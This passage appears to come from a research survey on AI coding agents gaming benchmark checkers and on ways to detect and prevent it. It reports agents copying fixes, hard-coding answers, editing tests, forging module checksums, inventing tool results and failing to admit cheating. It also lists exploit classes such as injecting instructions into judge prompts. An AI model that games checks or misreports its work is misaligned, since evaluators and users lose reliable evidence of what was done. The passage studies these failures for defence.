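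Cached answers can produce the largest false speed-ups. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speed-ups above 1,000×. The harness used the same input for every timed run, so the kernel could return its stored output after the first run. Zeng and colleagues found a similar weakness when they attacked their own checker during development. A cache made an encryption function appear 194 times as fast, while their real solution was 38 times as fast. They did not count this attack as a result for any model, and they now change the input slightly on every timed call.

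Other kernels skip part of the calculation. In the original KernelBench harness, the new kernel ran immediately after the reference program and reused the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that calculated only a tenth of the answer could pass because the rest was already there. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained to write kernels, fixes this by running the new kernel first. The model in CUDA-L1 also learned to shrink the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch of data. *CANN Bench* (2026), a kernel benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, guards against kernels that return an object that delays the calculation until the harness checks the answer, after timing has ended.

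A speed-up can be misleading without any gaming if the reference is too slow. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares kernels with a version of PyTorch that uses TF32, a faster but less precise way of multiplying matrices. Against this more realistic reference, the average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. If those averages applied to a real workload, the new kernels would increase running time by 14% instead of cutting it by the expected 30%. The benchmark also uses hidden tests, which caught kernels that worked only for particular input values.

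*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) measures a kernel's speed inside a full AI system, where later calculations use the kernel's output immediately. If the kernel hides work on another stream, that work either delays the whole system or leaves it with a wrong answer. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel cannot alter. The result is closer to the time a user would save. However, a kernel that accounts for 10% of the system's running time can speed up the whole by at most 11%, so a real improvement may be hard to distinguish from normal variation in timing.

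## Detecting gamed passes in evaluation runs

To correct a pass rate or a cost for gaming, evaluators need to know which passes an agent gamed, or at least how many, and the checker's result cannot show this. Sometimes the first clue is a score that looks too good. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside. Its SWE-Bench Pro score rose by about 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, enough for first place in the public ranking. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. The model had been reading fixes in the repository's history. After the team removed that history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, and then in web archives and package registries.

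A jump in the score reveals gaming only if it is large, recent and mostly confined to one benchmark. Evaluators therefore also run held-out tests, check for edited test files, use language models as judges, plant answers and question the model itself.

### Three detectors compared in EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three of these detectors with human review on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The agent had ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, a solution file, the visible tests with their expected outputs, and the script that ran them. It could edit any of these files. The researchers withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and did not tell the agent.

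They counted hard-coded answers and changes to the tests as reward hacking, except when an agent only deleted the test files. They classified heuristic solutions separately, as ones that follow some method but do not solve the problem in general. For example, a heuristic may search small inputs exhaustively and always return 0 for large ones.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table lists the number of submissions in each category.

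| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **145 unambiguous problems** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted test files | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| **9 ambiguous problems** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 | 2 | 0 |

On the unambiguous problems, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Two were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed the held-out tests too. The held-out tests added so little to what the judges found that Gabor and colleagues left them out of a second experiment with ten models.

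The check for edited test files raised six alarms on these problems, all for Gemini. In five cases, Gemini had deleted the test script after its solution passed, probably as routine cleanup. In the sixth, it edited the script to fix what it treated as an error in input and output handling, and the edit also removed the time limit. All six solutions were correct. The check takes little compute and is reliable for the files it covers, but it does not detect answers hard-coded in the solution.

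The judge was a language model that received the problem statement and the final code, but not the tests or the agent's trajectory. Gabor and colleagues compared seven models as judges on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were reward hacks. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks.

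Across all 308 submissions, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. Both misses involved a problem whose test was incorrect. Without seeing that test, the judge could easily mistake code written to match it for an honest error. One false alarm came from a program that calculated the right answer and then matched the exact number of decimal places the checker required.

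These are good results for clear cases, but 12 hacks is a small sample. With 10 of 12 found, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The measured rate may also be too high, because people reviewed the submissions that a detector had flagged and only spot-checked the others, so a hack that every detector missed would probably not be counted. Contest problems are easier to judge than large codebases, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges did much worse on SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench.

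The measured rate of gaming depended more on the definition of gaming than on the choice among the better judges. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, or 25.3% when heuristics also counted as reward hacking.

### Where the held-out tests come from

EvilGenie's held-out tests could add little because they came from the same pool as the visible ones. Suppose a problem has 30 tests, the evaluator withholds 9 at random, and a program has a fault that 3 of the 30 tests would trigger. If any of those three tests is visible, the agent sees a failure and can repair the fault. The held-out tests reveal a fault the agent never saw only if all three are among the nine, which has a probability of

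(9/30) × (8/29) × (7/28) ≈ 2%.

The probability is 30% for a fault that only one test triggers. It is zero for a fault that no test in the pool triggers, however the evaluator divides the pool. Claude's three undetected heuristics belong to the second group, since Gabor and colleagues attribute the heuristics' success to poorly spread test cases.

Held-out tests from the same pool work better against hard-coding. If the agent hard-codes answers to the visible tests that fail and leaves the fault in place, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the three tests that expose the fault is held out. A complete lookup table of answers to the visible tests would fail almost all the held-out tests.

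SpecBench's held-out tests combine features, so the final grade can reveal a fault in how those features work together even if it stayed hidden from the agent throughout the run. Such a failure alone does not prove gaming.

### An audit of 3,810 passing runs

Held-out tests cannot detect that an agent copied a correct fix, but the trajectory usually shows it. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 combinations of model and benchmark.

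A program first searches each trajectory for signs of gaming, such as access to the repository's history, outside websites or grading files. If the agent viewed an old commit, the program measures how much of it reappears in the submission. In one GPT-5.6 run, 78% of the names in the code overlapped. A trajectory judge then reads every run, even if the program found nothing, and treats the pass as legitimate unless there is evidence of gaming.

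A second judge challenges the first. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second looks for a violation without being shown that verdict. If the first judge objected, the second checks whether the first judge's evidence holds up. A different model settles any disagreement, and disagreements changed 7.9% of cases. Unlike Cursor's judge, both judges are told that the run passed.

The audit has 14 categories of violation and 11 categories of other unearned passes. The table groups them by what happened in the run.

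| Label | What happened | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | The agent used a forbidden answer | 4 | It copied the fix from a later commit |
| Violation | It fitted its output to the checker or weakened the tests | 3 | It knew the first six characters of a hash and invented a constant that produced them |
| Violation | It knowingly ignored evidence of failure | 5 | Its change broke a test, so it ran a shorter suite that skipped the test and reported success |
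| Violation | It invented facts or tool results | 2 | A weather service returned an error, so it made up temperatures and credited them to Japan's weather agency |
| Other unearned pass | The work did not match the request | 4 | It edited a test file after the user had said this was unnecessary |
| Other unearned pass | The work was incomplete, inconsistent or unchecked | 5 | It claimed that a web page confirmed a fact the page had not shown |
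| Other unearned pass | The evidence was weak, or the gaming did not earn the pass | 2 | It tried to bypass the checker but failed, then passed another way |

Some of these boundaries are debatable. A stricter rule might count an unrequested edit to a test file as gaming, and inventing temperatures has little to do with gaming a software test. The separation is still useful because gaming and mismatches with the request occur in different places. These totals sum Luo and colleagues' counts across models, so a task counts once for each model that passed it.

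| Benchmark | Tasks passed | With a violation | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 458 | 138 (30.1%) | 35 (7.6%) |
| MCP Atlas (tool use) | 1,937 | 9 (0.5%) | 52 (2.7%) |
| SWE Atlas (test writing) | 312 | 15 (4.8%) | 7 (2.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 559 | 22 (3.9%) | 6 (1.1%) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 125 | 12 (9.6%) | 17 (13.6%) |

SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 70% of the violations, and most of those were possible because the agent could access the fixes. In MCP Atlas, other unearned passes outnumber violations by nearly six to one, so closing leaks there would remove few unearned passes, and better grading criteria would help more.

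The audit's accuracy is uncertain. Two researchers labelled 39 passes and agreed on 31. Whenever they disagreed, the same researcher was harsher. The judges matched all 31 agreed labels, but with so few cases their true accuracy could be as low as about 89%. These were also the cases clear enough for the researchers to agree on, so the result is only weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on borderline runs.

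### Suspicion scores in SWE-Marathon

An audit of passes alone misses failed attempts to game the checker. Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs, including the failures. With the help of a language-model judge, they gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based on what the commands and submitted code did, not on the agent's description of them. A score of 0.3 marks the first action that looks like an exploit, such as probing the verifier or drafting a bypass. A score of 0.85 or more means the submission itself contains a deliberate bypass.

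By these thresholds, agents attempted an exploit in 179 runs (13.8%), including the 132 in which they submitted one. In the other 47 runs, they tried or considered a shortcut but did not submit it. The verifier alone could not have distinguished those runs from honest failures. Most scores were near 0 or above 0.85, so small changes to the thresholds would probably not alter the rates much. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

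Gemini 3.5 Flash tried a clever exploit while building an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. The interpreter had to reject invalid programs. Gemini wrote a function that looked like a general validity check but rejected exactly the programs that the visible tests marked as invalid. A simple search for suspicious code would have missed the function, but its purpose was clear from the agent's stated plan. The exploit failed because the verifier rebuilt its test harness before grading.

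The labels also provide some of the missing evidence on cost. Desai and colleagues report that attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. If these figures cover whole runs, models in this benchmark typically took shortcuts early rather than after a long honest attempt.

Desai and colleagues did not measure how often their audit misses gaming, and they treat their rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable if the judge rarely flags honest runs, but frequent false alarms can make the measured rate too high.

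### Planted answers

Planted answers, as in BAITBENCH and CheatBench, make detection much simpler, because a program can often detect from the logs whether an agent took one. Thaman's fixed rules for searching such logs raised few false alarms.

The method detects cheating only through routes the evaluator prepared. An agent that ignores the planted file and finds another copy of the answer online may look honest. The measured rate also depends on what the evaluator plants. Gabor and colleagues cite cheating rates of about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, where passing requires a wrong answer. On EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems, where the required answer is often valid but arbitrary, the same models hard-coded answers in 44% and 33% of cases. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is at least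 correct. With so few ambiguous problems, the exact rates are unreliable.

Planted answers therefore cannot show how many passes an agent gamed on an existing benchmark, but they can help test a judge by supplying runs in which the evaluator already knows the agent took a forbidden answer.

### Asking the model

It would be much cheaper to ask the model whether it cheated, but o3 did not always admit it to METR.

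The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied such admissions more systematically in cybersecurity tasks, where the model had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI tested five models in 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The Decoder reports that a trajectory judge found attempted cheating in 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% by three OpenAI models.

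When AISI asked about these runs, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they mentioned the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks could reflect a real misunderstanding. An admission is useful evidence that a pass was gamed, though a model's denial does little to rule it out.

A model's written reasoning was not a reliable sign of cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the cheating action in 87% of cases, because it adjusts how much it writes before each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it. A judge that relied on the reasoning would therefore miss many cases, especially in models that write less.

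The assignment in these tasks is to break into a system, so the boundary between permitted and forbidden attacks may be harder to follow than a rule against copying a fix. The cheating rates do not apply to programming, and the admission rates may not either. The gaps in the written reasoning are more likely to appear in programming too, because Opus 4.7 also controls how much reasoning it writes there.

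Records outside the trajectory can help detect gaming. In one incident, a task that AISI had misconfigured was impossible to solve, and a model set off a security alert by running code on an external service to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure. Adams and colleagues likewise log agents' network requests and continue to review samples of runs, because their judges catch only already known kinds of gaming. Training a model against any detector can also make the detector less effective, because the model may learn to game in ways the detector misses.

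### Correcting for judge error

A judge's flagged rate includes false alarms and leaves out the gaming it missed. Let t be the true share of gamed runs. The judge's sensitivity is the share of gamed runs it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest runs it leaves alone. Then

flagged rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

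Suppose a judge flags 12% of runs as gamed, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of gaming is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.2%. In 1,000 runs, about 82 would be gamed, and the judge would flag 74 of them. It would also flag 46 of the 918 honest runs, so about 38% of its 120 flags would be false alarms.

When gaming is uncommon, specificity matters more than sensitivity, because there are many more honest runs to flag by mistake. The table shows how the estimate changes when the judge still flags 12%.

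| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 11.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 10.8% |

When gaming is rare, a larger share of a judge's flags are wrong. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's judge missed 16.7% of the gaming in its GPT-5 evaluation and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR put GPT-5's rate of gaming at 2.3%. At that rate, a judge with these error rates would flag about 6.4% of runs, and about 70% of its flags would be wrong. People would have to review the flags before using them to label individual runs.

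The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. If an evaluator checks 100 honest runs and finds five false alarms, the specificity could plausibly be from about 0.89 to 0.98. In the example with 12% flagged, the true rate could then be anywhere from 1% to 11%, even if everything else were known exactly. A negative corrected rate means the judge flagged fewer runs than its assumed false alarms alone would produce, so the assumed specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

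Evaluators should measure a detector's error rates on the benchmark they are using and, where possible, on the model they are testing. Error rates measured on EvilGenie, for example, would not suit a repository benchmark. If a judge relies partly on written reasoning, assuming the same sensitivity for every model would underestimate gaming by models that write less of it.

### What an evaluation report should state

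A reader can interpret a pass rate much better if the report includes the following:

- The definition of gaming, with the treatment of heuristics, lookups and mismatches with the request.
- The exact instructions, and whether the agent could reach the internet, the repository's history or the grading files. Adams and colleagues added an explicit ban on copied solutions to their prompts, partly so that an agent could no longer be excused for misunderstanding the rules.
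- The raw and earned pass rates with the number of tasks behind each, and a sealed pass rate if the evaluator reran the tasks.
- Which runs the evaluator audited, and whether the gaming rate counts attempts or only gamed passes.
- What each detector had access to, which model served as judge, and how the judge's labels compared with those of people, including the number of gamed and honest runs they checked.
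- Spending on gamed, honest and failed runs, so that readers can calculate the cost per success.

Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks and the judge in the example above flags 36 of the passes, or 12%. The raw pass rate is 60%. Counting every flagged pass as a failure gives an earned rate of 52.8%. Correcting for judge error reduces the estimated number of gamed passes to about 25 and raises the earned rate to 55%. If the judge's specificity was estimated from only 100 honest passes, the report should add that the corrected rate could be from about 53% to 59%.

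## Finding and repairing weaknesses in the checker

Judges and log searches find gaming only after an agent has run, and they miss some of it. Before publishing scores, benchmark developers can also test the checker for weaknesses by giving it submissions whose correct grades they know.

### Submissions with a known grade

The simplest test of a checker uses an agent that does nothing. If an empty submission passes, the checker isn't measuring any work. The reference solution must pass, because otherwise the task may be impossible. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds two less obvious cases. An agent that states the required outputs without making the required changes should fail, and an output with an acceptable alternative spelling should pass.

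One paper examines a benchmark whose checker replays the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out the expected result. If the replay leaves changes behind, grading can alter the state it is meant to measure. The checker should therefore give a run the same verdict if it grades it twice or grades the runs in a different order. If grading crashes, the checker should restore the state and report the error.

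Repeated grading also exposes tests that pass or fail at random. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which has 110 tasks in a networked game engine, graded every reference solution twice, and all 220 runs passed. It also regraded all 1,210 agent submissions and got the same verdicts. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed a test, it traced 819 to a requirement named in the task, so it is less likely that the tests rejected them arbitrarily.

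These controls are necessary, but a checker can pass them and still be easy to game. SWE-bench's tests fail without the fix and pass with it by design, yet a nine-line configuration file passes almost every task. So developers also have to attack the checker with submissions that try to pass without solving the task.

Zeng, Liu and Lin found and repaired weaknesses in their checkers while developing Multi-step SWE. In one task, a background process overwrote the file that held the grade. In another, the submitted program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. In a third task, which asked for a compiler, the submission unpacked the official compiler from a compressed file. After each successful attack, they added a check, then confirmed that it blocked the attack and that the reference solutions still passed.

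### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

BenchJack, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the SWE-bench exploit, automates these attacks. It uses a coding agent, Claude Code in their experiments, to map how a benchmark grades submissions and where data from the agent being tested enters the grader. The coding agent then searches the benchmark's code for eight classes of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it.

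The exploit is meant to get the highest possible score without solving any task. It has to run through the benchmark's official entry point with a simple agent, and may use only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. The table gives an example of each class of flaw.

| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and checker share an environment | SWE-bench loads a configuration file from the patch along with the tests |
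| The answers are within reach | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| The checker executes the agent's input | AgentBench passes an answer to a Python function that runs text as code |
| The answer can instruct a language-model judge | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
| Text matching is too loose | In WebArena, one answer that lists the numbers from 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" matches many short answers |
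| The scoring logic has a gap | MLE-bench does not count a run as failed if the grader crashes |
| The checker relies on output the agent can change | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | AgentBench lets a container control Docker on the host machine |

Wang and colleagues found 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score. The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, they passed less than 90%.

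A benchmark that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the same team's earlier exploits scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing. In the later audit, exploits passed at least 90% of OSWorld's tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Patches worked poorly where the agent being tested shared an environment with the checker, because blocking one file or command left others that the agent could use.

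On the four benchmarks that had responded well (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro), the researchers continued to alternate attacks and patches. After three rounds, BenchJack could game fewer than 10% of the tasks on each. It could game none on WebArena or OSWorld, though a stronger attacker might still find exploits there.

### Exploits and published scores

BenchJack's near-perfect score on a benchmark does not show that any published score came from the same exploit. Agents in ordinary evaluations are told to do the tasks and usually cannot see the grader, whereas BenchJack is told to avoid doing the tasks and reads the grading code before it plans an attack.

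Three results from versions of Terminal-Bench show how much hacking rates depend on whether agents are told to game the checker and can see its code. BenchJack could game nearly all of the 89 tasks. Another audit told agents to game Terminal-Bench 2.0, which also has 89 tasks, but withheld the checker's code, and they succeeded on 47 (53%). In ordinary runs on the later Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues found violations in only 3.9% of passes. The models and versions differ, and the last figure is a share of passes instead of tasks, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

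Published scores on a vulnerable benchmark can be inflated, sometimes by a simpler method than the one an auditor found. On SWE-Bench Pro, most violations came from looking up the fix rather than tampering with the tests. Checking whether a particular score is inflated requires examining the trajectories behind it or rerunning the benchmark with these methods blocked.

### Weak-to-strong hardening

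The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes from Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They ask whether a weaker model can repair checkers well enough to resist exploitation by a stronger one. Developers face this problem whenever they publish a benchmark for future models.

The method first moves grading into a separate container and copies only the expected output files into it. Then a weaker model, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, attacks the checker with full access to its code. A fixer, also a weaker model, patches the checker against each successful attack, and the next attack targets the patched version.

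The method accepts a patch only if it passes three tests. A review must find that the patch does not weaken the checks or change the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a model that has not seen the checker must solve the task from its instructions. In one case, a patched checker accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new, legitimate one because the patch had stopped copying a file the new solution needed. The last test caught this, and the fixer restored the file.

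The researchers measured the results with stronger models that had not been used in the repairs. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Attempt by Claude Opus 5 | Original checker | Separate container only | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt to solve the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
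| Attack with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs blocked most attacks by an agent that could not see the checker, and did little harm to ordinary attempts. But an agent that could read the checker's code still succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time. The gap was wider on 53 KernelBench tasks, where after hardening Opus 5 never succeeded without the code but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping the checker secret, which is difficult for a public benchmark.

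Alternating between attacks and repairs worked better than making one large repair. When the fixer received up to 15 attacks at once and made a single validated repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks with access to the code. A task based on a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, suggests that this is because a repair can create a new weakness. The attacker replaced a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. The fixer then wrote its own function, but the attacker found a way to overwrite that too, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests.

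*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes SplitBench, a design that depends less on secrecy. Like the strict evaluator of Hu and colleagues, it separates the submitted program from the program that judges its output, and the expected answers never enter the agent's environment. The judging side can also generate test inputs from a secret random seed, so an agent that knows the grading code still cannot predict them. SplitBench would stop a submission from forging its result, but the tests still have to cover what the task requires.

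### New tests for each submission

A fixed test suite checks only for the faults its writers anticipated. TestJack, the audit by Yao and colleagues that found the undecompressible snapshots, addresses this problem by writing new tests after examining a submission.

In TestJack, an auditing agent lists the task's requirements and looks for any that the submission may have missed. It then writes a test that the reference solution passes and the submission fails. A reviewing agent checks that the task requires the tested behaviour, without relying on the reference solution. If the reviewing agent approves the test, TestJack counts the original pass as refuted, and anyone can rerun the test to confirm the failure.

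The reviewer matters because a reference solution often contains choices that the task leaves open. In one DeepSWE task, many submissions failed when the name of an output file contained a colon. The instructions were unclear about such names, so TestJack recorded a fault in the instructions and left the submissions marked as passing.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
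|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The 1,545 passes that TestJack refuted include honest oversights as well as gaming, so 34.4% is not a gaming rate. DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refutations, and the figure for SWE-Marathon comes from only 28 passes on two tasks. Language models made the final judgments about what each task required.

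The corrected pass rates can be too low because TestJack examines only submissions that passed. All the SWE-Bench Pro submissions came from GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting. At a higher setting and with a different harness, the same model solved 95.5% of the tasks in the repaired benchmark. These changes explain part of that difference, but many of the original failures were probably correct submissions that failed because the tasks were faulty.

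Yao and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that audits a sample of submissions for each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the passes that the full audit had refuted, but the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of its refutations. It is therefore better suited to choosing passes for closer inspection than to correcting a score. The cheaper version cost an estimated $4,037 for 2,931 passes, or 15.4% of the cost of the full audit, which implies about $9 per pass for the full audit.

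SWE-ABS, an earlier method that strengthens tests before it sees any submissions, found only 9.9% of the passes that TestJack's full audit refuted. This supports writing tests after seeing the submissions, though the comparison treats TestJack's own audit as the standard.

Hardening and TestJack complement each other. Hardening repairs the checker once, which makes cheating harder in every later submission. TestJack costs more because it examines each submission, but it can catch honest mistakes that no attacker would think to make.

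### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues combined automated audits with human review to revise SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and retired 89.

After earlier rounds of repair, two audits used language models to look for remaining faults. The first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and harness attempted every task, and a judge decided whether the model or the task was responsible for each failure. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed. Some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

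For example, one task asked for a scanner that lists applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the scanner had to use the application's folder name instead. Two agents followed the instructions and returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample".

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, so relying on the automated audits alone would have led to unnecessary changes. More than half of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

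The engineers could correct a task's instructions but could not change its test to match them, because a weaker test would measure something else. For example, they added the missing rule about ".app" to the scanner task's instructions. They did not write new tests for the 34 tasks whose tests were too weak, and retired 33 of those tasks.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution using only the revised instructions. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass by this engineer is stronger evidence that the instructions are sufficient than a pass by a model, which might remember the published fix. It does not show that the tests would reject every wrong solution.

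The repairs removed false rejects. On 18 of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system that attempted the old version had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. The old checker had also failed 44 runs because the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests needed to replace. The new checker restores such files first.

Most of the repairs did not change the instructions or tests. For 223 of the 391 repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop the checker from running unrelated tests.

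### Forged dependencies

The repaired benchmark also uses what Dan and colleagues call a locked protocol. While the agent works, its container can connect only to the server that runs the model. The harness disables web tools that run outside the container, and the repository's history no longer includes the fix. When the network was open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository.

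Closing the network led some agents to fake packages they could no longer download. Go programs depend on packages called modules. Go caches downloaded modules on the machine and records their checksums in `go.sum` to detect altered copies. An agent sometimes wrote a fake module, put it in the cache and invented a matching checksum. The project then compiled, and the tests passed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash forged checksums or edited the cache in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling each forged a module version. All of these submissions passed in the agent's container, but the tests failed when the harness applied each patch to a fresh copy of the original container, where the fake module did not exist. The same step defeats a cruder attack that had received full marks from the old checker, in which a test script replaced the `python3` program with one that printed "PASSED".

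A fresh container cannot catch a fake library that is part of the patch. An agent can add an imitation of the missing library to the project's own files, along with a `replace` directive that makes Go use the imitation instead of the real module. Dan and colleagues therefore search patches for such directives, for checksums of modules that the original container lacks, and for large new folders that resemble an outside library. Projects sometimes include local copies of libraries for good reasons, so patches with these signs should be reviewed rather than automatically rejected.

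How well a clean container protects against tampering depends on what the harness copies into it. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories, copies the agent's entire workspace. This discards packages installed outside the workspace but keeps local dependencies and compiled files, where a forgery could survive. The harness for Multi-step SWE rebuilds the program from source, so a tampered binary has no effect.

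### The costs of sealing

A sealed evaluation measures a narrower set of skills than most programming jobs require, because it doesn't test whether an agent can find documentation online or choose packages. Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% under the locked protocol suggests that these particular tasks rarely require those skills. The result may not apply to work with unfamiliar or recently changed libraries.

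islo-labs' *reward-hack-bench* tests network restrictions on eight tasks whose prompts encourage the agent to retrieve the solution. According to its publisher, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in every run with an open network, and a suitable restriction reduced this to zero without reducing honest solutions. Eight tasks are too few to show that restrictions have no cost in general.

In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 32 tasks download dependencies during testing, so the harness restores public network access for grading. Submitted code runs at that point and could, in principle, retrieve an answer. Allowing access only to the required packages would be safer, but someone would have to maintain the list of allowed packages.

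Stricter tests can reject correct solutions. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of server software, used a reviewing agent to remove 113 proposed tests that required behaviour the specification did not clearly call for. Weak-to-strong hardening has the same problem. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues removed the three tests for patches, Opus 5's ordinary pass rate on Terminal-Bench was 71.2% instead of 91.2%, while attacks with access to the code succeeded only slightly less often (57.5% instead of 63.1%).

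Even with those safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary pass rate on SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks, fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The drop may overstate the harm, because the ordinary rate includes gamed passes, and some of the lost passes could have been gamed.

Memorised answers can also remain a problem, because the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were public before the models it tests were released. To guard against memorised outputs, Zeng, Liu and Lin change the inputs of some official tests, such as the account balances in Ethereum tests. A model that remembers the original program can still pass the altered tests, so their checkers for PHP and Ruby also compare the structure of the submitted code with that of the original. This can reveal a copy even if the model has renamed everything.

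## Auditing coding agents in real software work

A team that uses a coding agent on its own software usually has no reference solution, because the agent's job is to write the first one. The agent may also write the tests, and the team normally welcomes it looking up a fix. Defective code harms the team when the team accepts it as finished, whether the agent gamed the checks or made an honest mistake.

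Those checks are often incomplete. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents left the tests unchanged in 50.4% of the 4,387 pull requests in which they changed program code. Existing tests may still cover such changes, but not reliably. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had added to Java projects and 27.0% of those in Python projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

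### Pressure to raise a score

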